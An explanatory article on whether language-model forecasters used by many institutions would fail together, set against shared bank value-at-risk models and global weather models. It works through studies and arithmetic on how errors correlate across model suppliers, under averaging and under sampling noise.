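# Language model forecasters compared with shared financial and weather models: what changes the risk of failing together

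## How did earlier shared models make institutions fail together?

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a large amount of text, to continue whatever text it receives. It can give a probability that, for example, a central bank will cut interest rates by March. A language model forecaster consists of the model, the wording of the request, the documents a search supplies, the settings that control randomness in the output, and the rule for averaging several answers. A few companies make the most capable models, so two banks, or a bank and a ministry, may well rely on the same one without knowing it. If that model is wrong about a question, many institutions may be wrong in the same direction at the same time, which is called correlated failure. This can do more harm than the same number of scattered mistakes, because when mistakes are scattered, some institutions are still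 able to help the others.

Banks have measured their trading risk with a small family of statistical models since the 1990s, and weather services have relied on a handful of global models for even longer. Writers on AI and financial stability often cite such precedents. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026) liken reliance on a few pre-trained AI models to reliance on a few credit-scoring models, and warn that uniform models leave everyone with similar, correlated exposures. The warning is reasonable, but banks and weather services came to fail together in quite different ways, and it matters which of these a language model forecaster would follow.

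### Value at risk and selling by rule

Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated small share of days. Bank regulators of the 1990s set the share at 1%, or about two and a half trading days a year. In its simplest version the calculation fits on one line. Take $100 million of shares with a yearly volatility of 16%. Over 250 trading days that makes a daily standard deviation of 16%/√250, or about 1.01%, and if daily returns follow a normal curve,

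value at risk = 2.33 × 1.01% × $100 million ≈ $2.4 million,

where 2.33 is the number of standard deviations beyond which the worst 1% of days lie.

If the bank caps its value at risk at $2.4 million and volatility rises from 16% to 40%, value at risk on the same shares becomes $5.9 million. The bank must then sell 60% of them to get back under the cap, even if it thinks they are cheap. *The Emperor has no Clothes* (Daníelsson, 2001) reports that volatility rose this much for some assets in the Russian crisis of 1998. Other firms with similar models and caps must sell as well, and their sales push prices down and volatility up, which raises everyone's value at risk again. Daníelsson argues that this made the 1998 crisis worse because most institutions used similar techniques, breached their limits together and moved from volatile assets to stable ones. The Warwick Commission, a panel on financial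 reform convened by the University of Warwick, describes the same spiral, in which a rule that has become a standard obliges every regulated institution to sell the same asset at once.

Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, compare the process to the wobble of London's Millennium Bridge. A gust of wind moved the bridge slightly, pedestrians sensibly adjusted their stance, and because they all did so at the same moment, they moved it further. In the paper's mathematical model, banks with plenty of capital make the market calmer than it would be without them, because they can absorb what others want to sell. Volatility rises sharply only after losses have reduced that capital and the limits begin to bind, so a shared rule can look harmless or even helpful for years. In earlier simulations for *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics*, Danielsson, Shin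 and Zigrand (2004) found higher volatility and lower average prices under a value-at-risk limit.

The crash of October 1987 came before value at risk was in wide use, but the same kind of rule was central to it. Portfolio insurance, a service for pension funds and other large investors, used a formula that reduced the proportion of a fund held in shares as the market fell. A 10% fall typically required sales of more than 20% of the portfolio. The official inquiry, by the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), estimated that such formulas governed $60 billion to $90 billion of assets. From Wednesday 14 to Friday 16 October, poor trade figures and a tax bill aimed at takeovers brought the market down by about 10%. The Task Force estimated that the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion of shares by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. They began Monday with more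 than $8 billion of shares still to sell, and other traders, who could work this out, sold ahead of them.

That Monday the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. Portfolio insurers sold stock index futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, which was over 40% of the day's futures volume excluding the exchange's own market makers. Three firms accounted for $2.8 billion of those sales. The insurers still sold only a fraction of what their formulas required, which the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms put at $20 billion to $30 billion over the whole episode.

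*A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) records that regulators and exchanges disagreed about how much of the crash to blame on portfolio insurers. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's inquiry treated portfolio insurance as one source of selling among many, and the acting chairman of the futures regulator said that the trading patterns did not fit the theory of a downward spiral. The Task Force's figures show that the insurers sold heavily and by formula, but not how far prices would have fallen without them. Whatever their effect on prices, many investors had to sell on the same day because they followed the same sort of rule, which contained no forecast of prices. They also shared a belief that there would be buyers, which was true for any one of them selling alone but false when they all sold at once. A week before the crash, Carlson notes, the *Wall Street Journal*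 had reported fears that portfolio insurance might turn a decline into a rout.

In the week of 6 August 2007, several of the most successful quantitative hedge funds suffered record losses, and one Goldman Sachs fund lost over 30% of its value. Many quantitative funds bought shares that scored well on measures such as book value relative to price and bet against shares that scored badly, so their returns depended little on the direction of the whole market. Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, suggest that one or more large funds sold their holdings quickly because they needed cash or wanted to reduce borrowing. This moved prices against every fund with a similar portfolio, and those funds then cut their own positions, which moved prices further. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell appear to have pulled back from 8 August, when they were most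 needed.

Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' actual positions, so they simulated typical strategies on market data, and they call their account speculative and tentative. The strategies' strong recovery on 10 August supports that account, because it fits forced selling better than a sudden discovery that the shares were bad. Shared opinion did play a part, since the funds held similar portfolios because they ranked shares in similar ways. But having to sell at the same time was enough to cause losses, even if the rankings were right.

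Institutions can fail together through shared beliefs or shared actions. With shared beliefs, they hold the same mistaken view of the world, and each suffers when it proves wrong. Shared actions cause harm because institutions do the same thing at the same time, whether or not anyone's view was mistaken. The financial cases mostly involve shared actions, but shared errors were present too. When Daníelsson tried several types of risk model on data from the 1990s, every type overstated the risk of bonds and understated the risk of Microsoft shares, so a bank that switched types would have kept the error. But a wrong risk estimate does not bring down a market by itself. In a simulation of AI agents that manage clients' savings, *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) likewise traces market-wide selling to synchronized automatic rules rather than to the agents' shared views.

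### One forecast of the weather

Weather forecasting depends on shared models at least as heavily as banking does. A handful of centres, including the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the national services of the United States and Britain, run models of the whole atmosphere, and most other forecasts start from their output. Smaller countries' weather services feed it into more detailed models of their own regions, and private firms turn it into products for airlines, insurers and electricity traders. Traditional global models divide the atmosphere into a grid of cells and use the laws of physics to compute how wind, temperature and moisture in each cell will change over the next few minutes. They repeat this step until they reach the day being forecast. The European Centre now also runs a machine-learned model, which starts from the same estimate of current conditions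 as its traditional one.

Weather centres rely largely on the same observations, because governments exchange data from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations. Several times a day, each centre takes its most recent short forecast, corrects it towards the new measurements, and restarts the model from the result. An error about where a storm is now may therefore last only hours, but a fault in how the model forms clouds remains after every restart. A gap in the observations over an ocean can also mislead all the centres at once.

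Small errors in the starting state also grow, until after a week or two they swamp the forecast. So the centres run a weather ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions or physics. The spread of these forecasts is meant to show the uncertainty. The European Centre's main ensemble has long had fifty altered runs and one unaltered run.

In weather forecasting, institutions fail together when they believe the same wrong forecast. If nearly every model run misses a snowstorm, the airline, the road crews and the power company are all unprepared on the same morning. Their losses add up but don't compound, because being unprepared doesn't bring more snow. Daníelsson points out that a meteorologist can forecast the weather without changing it, whereas a forecast of market risk changes that risk once enough people act on it.

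The two cases differ in how people use the forecast, not in what it predicts. When electricity traders share one wind forecast, their trades will move the price of power, though not the wind. People who share a belief will also act alike wherever they trade with one another or draw on the same limited supply.

### The parts of a language model forecaster

Suppose a pension fund wants the probability that a central bank will cut its interest rate by 31 March. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how systems that could supply it generally work. The system starts with a question and the information available at the time, takes steps such as searching or calculating, and then gives a forecast. In the simplest design, the model takes no such steps and answers directly from what it has already learned.

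The central part of the system is the model, a very large set of numbers fixed in training. The training text contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. Institutions that use the same version of a model use the same numbers, so they share any errors it has learned about central banks. The model is the part of the system most like a common risk formula or a global weather model.

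The fund's staff then write a prompt with the question and the rules for settling it, such as whether a cut announced in March but effective in April counts. They may add instructions, for instance to start from how often the bank has cut rates in the past. Each institution can write its prompt differently.

The next step is retrieval. The system searches for documents and gives them to the model, which can then use news from after its knowledge cutoff. The system may search, read and search again, or hand a calculation to a separate statistical program. Users share part of this component. A fund has private research that nobody else can search, but a public search on interest rates is likely to lead it and its competitors to many of the same articles.

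The model generates its answer one word fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Because of this sampling noise, two runs on an identical prompt can take different lines of reasoning and end at, say, 35% and 45%. Users of the same model therefore share a distribution of possible answers but can receive different answers from it.

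Last, the fund may run the system twenty times and take the mean or median, or it may average the answers of models from several companies. Each user chooses its own averaging rule, and how much that choice matters depends on what the user averages, as the arithmetic below shows.

Xu and colleagues reported in August 2026 that systems with retrieval and explicit reasoning have come close to the accuracy of human forecasters on selected sets of questions, though the work they drew on predates the current generation of models. They found no good evidence that language models beat specialised statistical methods at extending a series of numbers. Cecchetti and colleagues cite the European securities regulator's finding that asset managers use AI, including language models, mainly to support decisions that people make. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors in which 62% said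 they used AI tools for investment decisions. Neither finding separates forecasts of the probability of future events from other uses of AI, so it is uncertain how many institutions already act on such forecasts.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

Suppose that N forecasters answer the same questions. Let each one's error average zero and have variance s², and let the errors of any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their average error is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

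[Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²] / N² = s²[r + (1 − r)/N].

Only the second term shrinks as forecasters join. With s = 0.2 (twenty percentage points), r = 0.5 and N = 100, the variance is 0.04 × 0.505 = 0.0202, so the standard deviation of the average error is about 0.14. It would be 0.02 if the errors were independent. Adding ninety-nine forecasters to the first reduces the typical error from 0.20 to 0.14, and adding a million more would leave it at 0.14. The remaining variance, rs², comes from the error that all the forecasters share.

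The same result can be expressed as an effective number of independent decision-makers, which Kohli calculates as N/[1 + (N − 1)r]. For these values, it is 100/50.5, or about two. Kohli calculates roughly the same number for the AI agents of ordinary investors at today's concentration of chatbot use, where a single provider has about 80% of the market. But that calculation uses the correlation between the agents' views, while r in the variance formula is the correlation between forecasters' errors. The error correlation can be much lower, since two forecasters may agree simply because both are right.

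The cleanest definition of a forecast's error is its distance from the best probability that anyone could have given at the time. Nobody can observe that probability, so researchers compare forecasts with the outcome, which is either 0 or 1. Bad luck then affects every forecaster's error in the same way, which makes the measured r higher than faults in the models alone would produce.

The formula describes an average, but it can also be used to estimate how many institutions will go wrong together. Each institution's error is the sum of a common part with variance rs² and a private part with variance (1 − r)s². In the example, each part has a standard deviation of 0.14. If the common part is 0.14 too high on some question and the private parts follow a normal curve, about 84 of the 100 institutions will overestimate the probability, compared with about 50 if their errors were independent.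 If the common part is twice as large, about 98 will. This calculation covers only the effect of shared beliefs, and selling in a market like that of October 1987 would add further losses.

Whether language model forecasters have a high r, and whether their users would harm each other if they did, depends on features that already vary among the older tools.

| Feature | Banks' risk models | Global weather models |
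|---|---|---|
| Fixed or random output | The standard formulas give the same number whenever the data and settings are the same | A single run is repeatable; an ensemble varies the runs on purpose |
| Local settings | Each bank chooses its model and span of data, within regulators' limits | Weather services add regional models and human judgement |
| Source of data | Past market prices, which all banks can see | Largely the same observations, fresh several times a day |
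| Testing | A year gives about 250 daily results, but few or none from a crisis | Measurements check every forecast within days, all over the globe |
| Feedback | Acting on the forecast moves the prices behind it | Acting on the forecast leaves the weather as it was |

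## Do language models from different companies make the same forecasting errors?

An institution can try to avoid repeating its competitors' mistakes by buying its language model from a different company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Chinese companies each train their own models, with their own staff and methods, but they use much of the same public text. Having several suppliers gives a market some protection against correlated failure only if their models go wrong on different questions. Otherwise, switching suppliers would help as little as switching risk models did in Daníelsson's tests, where every type of model misjudged bonds and Microsoft shares.

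### Three models on 568 questions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet from Anthropic and Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google. The questions came from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, and all had known answers by the end of 2025. Spiro gave each model the question and some background, and asked for a single number between 0 and 1. The models had no search tool, and a low temperature setting kept sampling noise small.

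Spiro subtracted the outcome from each forecast, so a forecast of 0.7 for an event that did not happen counts as an error of +0.7. The models' errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, with a mean of 0.77. All three models' forecasts were also too high, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro calls the models "a single oracle with noise" and argues that consulting all three provides barely more information than consulting one.

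The models were much less accurate than the Metaculus crowd's combined forecast, as measured by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The models scored between 0.161 (Claude) and 0.183 (GPT-4o), while the crowd scored 0.084.

Some of the events happened before the models' training ended, so their training data may have included the answers, a problem known as leakage. Spiro removed the 154 questions on which all three models were right with more than 95% confidence, and the mean correlation rose slightly, to 0.78. This check is imperfect because it misses leaks that affected only one or two of the models and throws out easy questions along with leaked ones. It also removes only questions on which all three models did well, so the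 questions they all got wrong make up a larger share of those left.

The models are old, too. Newer versions had replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro before the study appeared.

### What the outcome adds to the correlation

A correlation of 0.77 looks high, but the outcome that both errors contain could produce a figure like that on its own. Suppose that two forecasters know nothing and draw their probabilities out of separate hats. When an event happens, both forecasts are too low, and when it doesn't, both are too high. If y is the outcome and p is either forecast, the correlation between their errors is

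var(y) / [var(y) + var(p)].

If 40% of events happen, the variance of the outcomes is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If two forecasters pick probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the outcomes, with a variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 20 percentage points), their errors will have a correlation of 0.24/0.28, or about 0.86. That is higher than the correlation between the three models' errors.

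So the 0.77 can't show by itself that the models share faults. A rough estimate of what they do share is still possible, by taking out the luck that enters every model's error alike. Nobody can forecast luck, so it adds an equal amount to the variance of each model's error and to the covariance between any two models. Spiro's Brier scores, biases and correlations imply an average variance of 0.162 and an average covariance of 0.125. Luck can account for at most 0.084 of each, because the Metaculus crowd's score contains all the luck and the crowd's own mistakes as well. Taking out that maximum leaves

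(0.125 − 0.084) / (0.162 − 0.084) = 0.041/0.078 ≈ 0.5.

If luck played a smaller part, the answer lies between 0.5 and the original 0.77. Leaked answers would make this calculation unreliable. Unlike the crowd, the models also could not follow the news, so some of their shared error comes from not knowing about recent events. Even so, roughly half or more of the variance in the models' own errors seems to be shared. But the difference between two models' forecasts had a standard deviation of 24 to 29 percentage points, depending on the pair, which is a lot of variation if the models are treated as a single forecaster.

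Spiro compares the 0.77 correlation with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for members of human crowds, citing a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick. That paper's data included a Philadelphia Federal Reserve survey of professional economists, according to *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, an article from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, where Soll and Larrick teach. Those economists forecast quantities such as growth and inflation, not whether an event will happen. On yes-or-no questions, the same outcome would be part of every person's error, just as it is part of every model's, so a human correlation as low as 0.1 would be surprising.

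For the same survey, *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) estimated error correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation, depending on how far ahead the economists were forecasting. Economists' errors are correlated partly because they share opinions and partly because events such as a recession nobody foresaw make them all wrong at once. By these figures, three models from different companies look about as alike as a panel of professional economists, whereas Spiro describes them as three to five times more alike than people.

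Spiro also makes a smaller error in counting the three models as about 1.3 independent forecasters. Kohli's formula gives 3/2.54, or about 1.2. The 1.3 figure is 1/0.77, the limit the formula approaches as the number of equally correlated forecasters grows. If the correlation without luck is nearer 0.5, the three models count as about 1.5 independent forecasters.

Tests of more recent models gave similar results. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested four Claude models and two older Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba on 3,000 settled questions from the betting site Polymarket, again without a search tool. On questions settled from 30 June 2025 onwards, the mean correlation between the models' squared errors was 0.75 for pairs of Claude models and 0.53 for pairs of one Claude and one Qwen model. On questions settled before 2025, the figures were 0.53 and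 0.32.

Switching companies therefore lowered the correlation by about 0.2 in both periods, but it also meant switching to a weaker model. The larger Qwen model did no better than a constant forecast equal to the share of events that happened, and the smaller one did worse. Squared errors also depend on the outcome, so they can be correlated whatever the models know about the question. If every model answers close to 30%, all of them have a large squared error when the event happens and a small one when it doesn't. Li and colleagues suspect that this kind of hedging explains why the correlation was higher on the later questions.

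Error correlations from different studies are hard to compare. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of only 0.285 among seven models on questions with known answers, which makes them equivalent to 2.58 independent models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.68 between separate runs of the same model, lower than the figure for models from three different companies on Metaculus questions. This doesn't mean that a model resembles its competitors more than it resembles itself, because the questions were different and the 0.68 comes from marking each answer simply right or wrong. Measuring how a change of supplier affects shared errors requires comparing models on the same set of questions.

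### Human errors and model errors

Institutions that never use a language model could still share its errors if their staff pick them up from people who do. To test this, Spiro took 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first one after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved slightly towards the answers that the three models later gave. It may have moved that way anyway, because the models' answers lean towards the correct outcome and a crowd learns more about the outcome over time. After adjusting for the outcome, Spiro estimated that the crowd had moved 2.3% of the way towards the models' answers (95% confidence interval −2.7% to 7.3%).

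The study detected no spread of model errors into human forecasts, but it had only a 23% chance (its statistical power) of detecting a true effect as large as the one it estimated. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough, but by the usual calculation, 80% power would require about 1,300. The crowd had also had access to an early ChatGPT for only a few months, and not to the three models in the study. Metaculus also attracts practised forecasters, who are probably harder to influence than most office staff.

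Another comparison suggests that people's errors may influence the models'. Spiro sorted questions into five subjects and calculated the average error of the models and of the crowd in each. On questions settled before ChatGPT was released, the models' averages and the crowd's had a correlation of 0.87. In technology, both overestimated the chance of a yes by 25 percentage points. Spiro concludes that the models learned existing human biases from their training text. If so, a forecaster who asks a model for a second opinion may get a forecast with the same bias as their own.

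This is plausible, but five subjects are too few to establish it. On later questions the correlation fell to −0.28, and a change of that size could easily be chance. The crowd and the models are also scored against the same outcomes, so luck affects both. Only 16 of the technology questions came from before ChatGPT, and with so few, luck can shift the average error of each by up to 12 percentage points (one standard deviation). If an unusual number of expected breakthroughs didn't happen, both would look biased in the same direction even if neither had learned from the other.

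### The same wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests avoid part of this problem because each question has more than one wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses them to compare over 350 models. On Stanford University's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly from the three wrong options. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, most questions had ten options, and models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

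Two models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, but on Helm accuracy mattered more. Sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to the rate of agreement, while a rise of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added over 5. Pairs of accurate models agreed most, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for institutions because they will naturally want to replace one very good model with another, which may make many of the same errors.

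The company that made a model is not a reliable guide to which other models share its errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model from Google and a large Qwen model made more similar fact-checking errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on over 99% of the questions both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection between them.

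Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which each firm interviews its top-ranked quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from the set, around 20% got no interview. But 20 firms with identical, perfect judgement would all reject the same 75% of applicants, so the simulation measures how much the models agree, and only some of that agreement is error.

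The 33% and 13% benchmarks are also too low, because examiners write some wrong answers to be tempting. If one wrong option attracts 60% of mistakes and the other two attract 20% each, two models with nothing in common will still agree on 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 44% of the questions they both get wrong. Mistakes in the answer key also raise agreement, especially among the best models, which would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

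### Hard questions or shared faults?

Nikhil Garg, who worked on that study, also co-wrote the most serious objection to it. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that independent models will appear to fail together if some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each answer 70% of a test correctly. If their mistakes were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on 9% of the questions. But if half the questions are easy and half are hard, each model might get 95% of the easy ones right and 45% of the hard ones. Even with independent mistakes within each half, both models would then be wrong on 0.25% of the easy questions and about 30% of the hard ones, so differences in difficulty alone would raise the overall rate to about 15%.

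To allow for this, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates each model's ability and each answer option's difficulty from the results, then predicts how often each model should choose correctly. If the models share faults, their departures from these predictions should still be correlated. On both leaderboards, most of the apparent correlations shrank a great deal, and for some pairs of models the correlation went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

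That doesn't settle the matter, because the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own results. If every model has the same blind spot, the method records the questions they all miss as hard. Jo and colleagues show this with 57 small models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of them were random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees and should behave similarly. When the researchers analysed only the forests, they looked independent. Their similarity appeared only when the analysis included other kinds of model. The same happened with OpenAI's models on Helm.

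For Helm, the researchers can't tell whether the models are independent or so alike that the method cannot detect their dependence. The Hugging Face leaderboard, which has more varied models, gives a clearer result. Its models fall into two groups that match who built them and what they were built from, rather than which subjects they are good at, and this points to some real dependence. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently elaborate account of difficulty and ability can explain any pattern of agreement without dependence, so the analyst has to decide beforehand which kinds of agreement to attribute to difficulty and ability.

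If every bank's model misses the same question, the banks are wrong together, even if the question was hard. But what they can do about it depends on whom the question is hard for. An institution can ask people or use a statistical method if the question is hard only for language models, but if it is hard for everybody, changing suppliers won't help and the sensible course is to hold larger reserves, such as capital or road salt. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.084 and the models scored 0.161 or worse (lower is better), which suggests that many of those questions were hard mainly for the models, though the crowd's access to news must explain some of the gap.

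### Picking a team of models

Correlation between models' errors matters to a buyer only if it changes which forecasts are worth buying. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) asked which models to use when limited to five forecasts per question. They tested GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and a version of OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b further trained on forecasting questions. The models forecast 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that were settled between May and July 2025. The researchers gave the models documents gathered beforehand for each question, so this experiment included retrieval, unlike the Metaculus and Polymarket experiments described above.

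Averaging forecasts from several models gives a lower squared error than the models' average only when they disagree. The squared error of the average forecast exactly equals the models' average squared error minus the average squared distance of their forecasts from the average forecast. For example, if two models forecast 20% and 60% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40. Their average forecast of 40% has a squared error of 0.36. The reduction of 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the distance of each forecast from the average.

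Aitchison and colleagues tried all 101 possible teams of five forecasts with no more than three from any one model. The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. They then excluded each of these models in turn and found the best team without it. On a scale where a constant 50% forecast scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the best score fell by about 1.7 points without Grok 4, about 0.6 without the specially trained model, and under 0.1 without GPT-5 or without Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other models.

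These are small differences on a small test. Aitchison and colleagues used the same 113 questions to choose the best team and to score it, which favours whichever team was lucky, and they give no confidence intervals. If one team forecast 80% and another 70% on a single question, reversing that question's outcome would move the gap between their average scores by about 0.7 points, more than the specially trained model added. The researchers trust the ranking more than the numbers. They also measured how much the models' forecasts differed rather than their errors, and a model's forecasts can differ from the rest because they are wrong.

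Still, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the flagship models of rival companies, were almost interchangeable in the best team. The specially trained model started out as an OpenAI product, yet its forecasts were further from Gemini's than GPT-5's were. Extra training on forecasting questions set it apart more than development by a rival company did for Gemini.

### When models disagree about the same text

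Models do not give similar answers on every task. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven models from seven companies the transcripts of 1,946 conference calls from 2024, in which managers of large American firms answered analysts' questions. Each model scored every call on thirteen measures, such as how positive the managers sounded, how clearly they spoke and how much they talked about political risk. All the models received identical instructions and ran at temperature zero.

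The average rank correlation between two models' scores was only 0.52. Differences between the calls explained 34.4% of the variation in scores. Another 33.4% came from some models scoring consistently higher or lower than others, and the remaining 32.2% from models reacting differently to particular calls. The models agreed most about sentiment, where differences between the calls explained 74% of the variation. They agreed least on the task with the most exact instructions, which was to count specific items such as names, dates and sums of money and divide by the length of the text. Differences between the calls explained 4% of the variation in those scores.

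These are scores, not forecasts, and there is no correct score to compare them with, so the study cannot show how far the models' errors are correlated. It also used cheaper models from late 2025, and Boustanifar and Mansouri found that newer and stronger ones disagreed less. But the contrast with forecasting makes sense. A probability has a fixed meaning, and news reports, betting odds and past frequencies all lead competent forecasters towards similar numbers. Nothing comparable defines 0.6 on a scale of managerial clarity. An institution that asks a model directly for the chance of a default may get much the same answer as its competitors. If it instead asks the model to score company documents and feeds the scores into its own statistical model, its answer may well differ from theirs, though partly for reasons unrelated to the companies.

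### What mixing suppliers achieves

The three old models had a mean Brier score of 0.175 on Metaculus questions. Their reported biases and correlations imply that a plain average of their forecasts would have scored about 0.150. That is better than the best single model's 0.161, so consulting all three would have helped more than the phrase about a single oracle suggests, though most of the gap to the crowd's 0.084 would have remained. Newer models may gain less from averaging. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a World Cup experiment, the forecasts of seven models had a mean correlation of 0.943, and averaging them barely improved on the typical model.

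Adding suppliers would do little to change this. Under the averaging formula, returns diminish rapidly whatever the correlation, as Diebold and colleagues show for economists. Averaging three equally good and equally correlated forecasters gives two-thirds of the improvement that an unlimited number could, and averaging five gives four-fifths. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) similarly finds that a mixed team of language models can beat a team of individually more accurate models from one family, but that adding models cannot reduce error below a certain floor.

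Models that rely on the same evidence can make the same errors, which limits the benefit of combining them. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models read documents and judged how betting questions had turned out. Each was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 91% of the time, but it did worse than that. The errors of the models from DeepSeek and Meta had a correlation of 0.69. When one model failed, the others often failed too, typically because the documents were incomplete or misleading.

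Weather forecasters also combine models from several centres, for the same reason. Those models share observations and physics, but each centre makes its own approximations for clouds, soil and sea ice, and forecasters can check the results against daily measurements. They can soon learn that one model predicts temperatures that are too high over mountains and another predicts rain too early, and correct each before averaging them. Buyers of language models have much less evidence. The best team in the Metaculus tournament was judged on 113 outcomes, and suppliers are likely to replace their models before a few hundred more outcomes are known. Combining models from different suppliers therefore restores some independence, but less reliably than combining weather models, because buyers can't be sure which models differ, or where.

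Averaging several models makes each institution's forecasts more accurate, but if all institutions average the same models, it also makes their forecasts more alike. This applies to weather models as well. Suppose that three models put the chance of a bank failure at 20%, 30% and 70%, that institutions prepare if their forecast is above 50%, and that the bank does fail. If a third of the institutions use each model, the third using the last model are prepared. If every institution averages all three, every forecast is 40% and none are prepared. Over many questions, each institution will still do better with the average than with one supplier's model, but when the average is wrong, they will all be wrong together. For some to be prepared in those cases, institutions would have to use different mixtures of models, and some would have to accept a less accurate mixture.

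## Does randomness in a model's answers keep institutions from making the same error?

Sampling noise can lead two institutions that use the same model, prompt and documents to make opposite decisions, for instance if one gets a forecast of 45% and the other 55%. If such differences were large and lasted until the institutions acted, they would give some protection against correlated failure, even without a second model.

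### Why the same question gets different answers

Most of the variation comes from the random draw of each word fragment, and one different word early in an answer can change all the reasoning after it. To apply the temperature setting, the software raises each fragment's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the next word has an 80% chance of being "likely" and a 20% chance of being "unlikely". At a temperature of 1, these odds don't change. At 0.5 they become 94% and 6%, and at 2 they become 67% and 33%. At zero, the software always takes the most probable fragment.

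Temperature zero should therefore give the same answer every time, but it often doesn't. Servers process customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the computer adds long lists of numbers. The computer rounds after each addition, so the order can change the total. A machine that kept only three digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would still leave 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 and round that to 1,010. The differences inside a language model are far smaller, but they can change which of two almost equally probable fragments the model picks.

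*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the American AI company Thinking Machines, tests this effect. The company asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. When the company rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch size, all 1,000 texts were the same. In a separate speed test, the best rewritten version took 42 seconds to do work that normally takes 26.

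Customers who use a supplier's servers can't make this change themselves. Aitchison and colleagues list it as a cause of variation between runs of a forecasting system, along with temperature and searches that return different documents.

A standard value-at-risk formula has no randomness, so banks with the same portfolio, data and cap all exceed the cap on the same day. Some banks simulate thousands of random price movements instead, but they can reuse the random numbers to get the same result.

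### What averaging does to the differences

The error in a single answer has two parts. The shared error is the distance between the model's average answer to the question and the best probability that anyone could have given. The sampling noise is the distance between this particular answer and the average one. Let the shared error have variance c across questions and the noise have variance n. If each institution averages m answers, the errors of any two institutions have a correlation of

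c / (c + n/m).

With c = 0.03 and n = 0.01, the errors of two institutions that each ask the model once have a correlation of 0.03/0.04 = 0.75. If each institution averages ten answers, the correlation rises to 0.03/0.031, or about 0.97.

Institutions average answers to get a better forecast, but this reduces each one's typical error only from 0.20 to 0.18. It reduces the typical difference between the two institutions much more, from 0.14 to under 0.05. Even when institutions ask only once, most err in the same direction. If the shared error raises forecasts on some question by 0.17, which is one standard deviation, about 96 of 100 institutions will overestimate the probability if they ask once, and all 100 will if they average ten answers.

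*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) derives a similar formula for models that judge texts as people would. One part of the error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, and another part stays the same however many are taken. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that more repeats do not reduce the effects of the chosen model and temperature.

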